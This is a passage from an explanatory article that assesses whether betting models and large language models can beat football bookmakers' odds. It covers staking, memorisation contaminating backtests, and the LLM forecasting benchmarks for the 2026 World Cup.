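where 2.8 is the sum of the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84. The Premier League has 380 matches a season, so one bet on every match would take 23 seasons.

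Trying many strategies makes the problem worse. With a 5% margin, random bets at even chances lose 4.8% on average. If a researcher tries 20 worthless, independent strategies on one 380-match season, the best of them will, on average, show a profit of about 4%.

The human expert whom Grady and colleagues asked to build a betting model guarded against this. The expert designed about 260 features, tested them over several seasons with corrections for the number tried, and kept fewer than ten. Several that had worked for a few seasons failed the final check. The model then made 5.1% in the 2023–24 Premier League season, but from only 39 bets. It had a 38% chance of losing money, according to its own probabilities.

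Profit also depends on the bookmaker's prices. In that season's data, bookmakers' margins ranged from about 2% to 7%. Bettors with no skill lose on average about 2.0% of their stakes at the lowest margin and 6.5% at the highest, so the choice of bookmaker can turn a small loss into a small profit. A study that uses the best price from a large archive may include odds that were available only briefly or for small stakes.

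Even a real advantage may be hard to use, because many bookmakers limit the stakes or close the accounts of customers who keep winning. The most believable profits come from known disruptions that the market was slow to react to, such as the Bundesliga's return in empty stadiums, and they tend to disappear once the odds adjust.

### Language models and the memory problem

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make forecasts directly or write software that does so. Grady and colleagues tested the second approach by having five models bet through a simulated 2023–24 Premier League season at the real odds. The models received past results, player statistics and earlier odds, and each went through the season five times.

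| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The last column covers the matches the models bet on, where their probabilities were worse than the market's.

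Poor staking added to the losses. Many of the models discussed the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of a bankroll to bet for the fastest long-run growth:

share = (p × d − 1) ÷ (d − 1)

Kelly staking is dangerous when the gambler overestimates the chance of winning. At odds of 2.0, a Kelly gambler who believes a side has a 60% chance would stake 20% of the bankroll. If the true chance is 52%, every bet still has a positive expected profit, but a typical bankroll would shrink by about 70% over 100 such bets. Professional gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason.

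Another weakness of testing on a past season is that a language model may remember the results. The 2023–24 season ended before developers stopped collecting training data for these models. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled Burnley's 3–0 loss to Manchester City before deciding how to bet on the match, but then followed its statistical model instead, as instructed.

A model that would otherwise lose money can look profitable if it has memorized a small share of the results. If ordinary bets lose 5% on average and bets on memorized results always win at odds of 2.0, memorizing one result in 21 is enough to break even. General knowledge of the season can help too. The 2023–24 season averaged 3.28 goals a match, against a historical average of 2.67, so a model trained on that fact could have profited from betting on high scores without having memorized any individual result.

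Telling a model to ignore what it knows is unreliable. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) asks models to forecast the opening game of the 2026 NFL season as if it were 1 July, and limits their searches to news from before that date. The limit stops them from looking up the result but, as *LLM-SoccerArena* points out, it cannot remove what they learned in training. If memory had any effect in Grady and colleagues' test, it should have helped the models, so their losses are still informative and much easier to trust than a profit would have been.

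### Live forecasts of the 2026 World Cup

The safest test is a match that hasn't been played yet. Several groups recorded language models' forecasts before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup. LLM-SoccerArena, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) and *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts with betting odds. A fourth, *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), also used prices from the prediction market Polymarket.

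| Study | Models tested | Measure | Best model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-SoccerArena* | 7 | Brier score | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Ding and colleagues | 4 | Brier score | Claude Opus 4.8, 0.471 | 0.469 |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 6 | Accuracy | Claude Opus 4.8, 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | 13 | Accuracy | Claude Opus 4.7 with search, 70.7% | 68.3% (BetVictor), 65.4% (Polymarket) |

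These Brier scores add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so giving each outcome an equal chance would score 0.667.

The best models were about as good as the market, but none was clearly better. In LLM-SoccerArena, the best of seven models led the market by 0.001 over 104 matches, which is negligible. The six models in Wang, Bian and colleagues' test averaged 63.9% accuracy, slightly below the accuracy of always picking the bookmaker's favourite. In the fourth study, the systems and the market did not all forecast the same matches, so the reported lead of two to five percentage points is weak evidence.

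The market's own accuracy varied by almost as much between studies, from 64.4% in the test by Wang, Bian and colleagues to 68.3% in two of the others. Extra time may explain part of the difference. Wang, Bian and colleagues counted only the score after 90 minutes. Ding and colleagues intended to do the same, but for knockout matches that finished level they mention only penalty shootouts, so they may have counted extra-time wins as ordinary wins.

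Ding and colleagues also asked the models to place imaginary bets of up to $100 on each match. Their results show how little accuracy can say about profit:

| Forecaster | Accuracy of forecasts | Bets | Bets won | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 73 | 33% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 55 | 51% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 103 | 63% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 68% | 104 | 67% | +10.3% |
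| $100 on every favourite | 68% | 104 | 68% | +10.0% |

Claude picked about as many winners as the others but often bet on draws and outsiders that it thought were underpriced. More than half of its bets went against the market's favourite, and those bets lost 24%. Grok almost always backed the favourite and did about as well as it would have by backing every favourite. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament, and the return on 104 such bets has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, so the profits are not evidence of skill. The profits would also be too high if some extra-time wins were counted by mistake, since these bets pay out on the score after 90 minutes.

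Combining the models doesn't help much because they make similar forecasts. Ding and colleagues' four models had the same top pick in 92% of matches, and averaging the forecasts of the seven models in LLM-SoccerArena improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.005. All six models in Wang, Bian and colleagues' study predicted between 8 and 14 draws when there were 27.

Forecasts made before the tournament were slightly less accurate. Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, asked ten chatbots to predict the whole competition. Each chatbot got between 42 and 46 of the 72 group matches right (58% to 64%), and the more confident ones were no more accurate. Only one, GPT-5.5 Thinking, picked Spain as champion.

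*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports similar results over a wider range of events, 76% of them in sport, using a benchmark built on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Leading models had Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.22 on yes-or-no questions, about the same as the market's. But the top-ranked model, GPT-5, lost money on average, and most of the others returned less than 90 cents per dollar bet.

Newer models have since replaced all the ones that produced these results. By the time of the World Cup, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had already overtaken the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 used in the betting simulation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. It is unclear whether those would do better against the odds. According to the research group Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, two days before the tournament. Belshaw (2026), in *Using AI to predict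 the outcome of World Cup games*, reports that it got 46 of the 72 group matches right, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Is the information already in the odds?

One explanation for the lack of a clear advantage is that the odds already contain nearly everything a forecaster could know. Language models that match the market may be copying it. Ding and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the models' probabilities and the market's, and the odds appeared in every one of Claude's forecasts. In LLM-SoccerArena, access to the web improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512, but the models' forecasts also referred to betting markets far more often, so part of the improvement may have come from reading the odds. Copying can't explain all of their accuracy, though, because even without the web the models did much better than a forecast of equal chances. In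 Ding and colleagues' study, the odds appeared in only 12% of Gemini's forecasts, and it still picked mostly the same winners.

The other explanation is that the models lack important data or use it badly. Grady and colleagues didn't provide tracking data (the positions of players and the ball throughout a match), details of free kicks and corners, or the latest injury news, which closing odds can reflect. The 2017 challenge provided only scores. Missing data could explain much of the small gap between those models and the odds.

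Poor methods also contributed to the losses in the betting simulation. Most of the language models did not use the detailed player statistics they were given, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general way to handle newly promoted teams. On a checklist that Grady and colleagues drew up with betting professionals, the best model's strategy scored 26.5% and the human expert's scored 73.1%. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the checklist, its average loss fell from 11.2% to 0.7%, though they ran this version only three times. Better methods seem to have removed most of the loss without producing a profit, which is consistent with both explanations.

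More recent information doesn't always help much. In LLM-SoccerArena, forecasts made two hours before kick-off, when team news is often available, had Brier scores only 0.002 better than those made a day ahead. Late news may rarely change a team's chances by much, or the models may not have used it well.

A direct way to separate the two explanations is to combine a model with the odds and test the combination on later matches. If the combination beats the odds alone, the model contains information missing from the odds, even if its own forecasts are less accurate than the odds. Beal and colleagues' result suggests that a model can add such information, but the result needs to be repeated with closing odds and more recent seasons.

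There is much less evidence for cricket. Beal and colleagues cite an earlier survey that puts bookmakers' accuracy at about 64%, without giving the format. Believable T20 models reach at most about the same accuracy, including Kampakis and Thomas's model, which appeared to beat the bookmakers in England. Odds on smaller competitions may be less accurate than those on the Premier League, because fewer people study them, but bookmakers also tend to accept smaller bets on those competitions.
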